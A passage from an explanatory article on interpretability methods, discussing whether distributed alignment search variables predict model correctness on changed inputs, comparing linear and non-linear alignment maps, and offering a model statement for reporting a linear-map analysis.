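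The idea is that if a model has computed the variable properly on the test input, it is probably still using the same algorithm. The table compares this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a linear probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

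| Task and change | DAS variable | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Who receives the object? Names from another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Factual recall, new worked examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Instruction following, greater length | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

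The method was the best on eight of the ten changed tasks that Huang and colleagues tried, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average. Its advantage was clearest on tasks with a well-understood algorithm. On the exam questions, which range from law to abstract algebra, the researchers could model only the multiple-choice format, and the advantage was small.

Evidence like this could make linearity more than a convention. The search used only ordinary inputs, so the variables could easily have been useless once the inputs changed. Their success on new inputs suggests that DAS found something the model itself computes on them, which is close to what Geiger and colleagues mean by "native".

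Huang and colleagues say that language models' representations are neither fully linear nor fully non-linear, and their method works with any alignment map. A researcher could therefore repeat the experiment with neurons, rotations and RevNets to find out whether linear maps predict better than the others. If a RevNet had a higher IIA than the linear map on ordinary inputs but made worse predictions on changed ones, that would be strong evidence for the linear map. If it predicted just as well, linearity would be a convenience for that task. If it predicted better, researchers who used only linear maps would be missing something.

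Prediction also measures something that IIA does not. On ordinary inputs, variables with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some subspaces in early layers had high IIA and still predicted poorly on changed inputs, probably because the model computes those variables whether or not it answers correctly. When two alignments have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that predicts better.

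### A model statement

A paper that uses linear maps can state its assumptions in a paragraph. The following version is for the invented analysis with a linear IIA of 60%:

> We tested whether the model implements the algorithm at layer 12, using rotations that exchange 1, 4, 16 or 64 of 4,096 coordinates. We chose rotations because we want to control the variable with one fixed matrix. Linear probes can read the variable at this layer, but we have no independent evidence that a linear subspace isolates it. The best IIA on new inputs was 60%, compared with 50% for making no exchange. That rotation was right for 22% of the pairs where the answer should change and 98% of the pairs where it should not. We conclude that none of the rotations we found reliably controls the variable. The model may still have the variable, because it may store it non-linearly or at another site, or our search may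 have missed a better rotation. A RevNet scored 95% on this model but also 93% on an untrained copy, so we do not count its score as evidence for a non-linear variable. We would count a non-linear map as evidence if it worked on new inputs but failed both on the untrained copy and when we trained it on a false rule.
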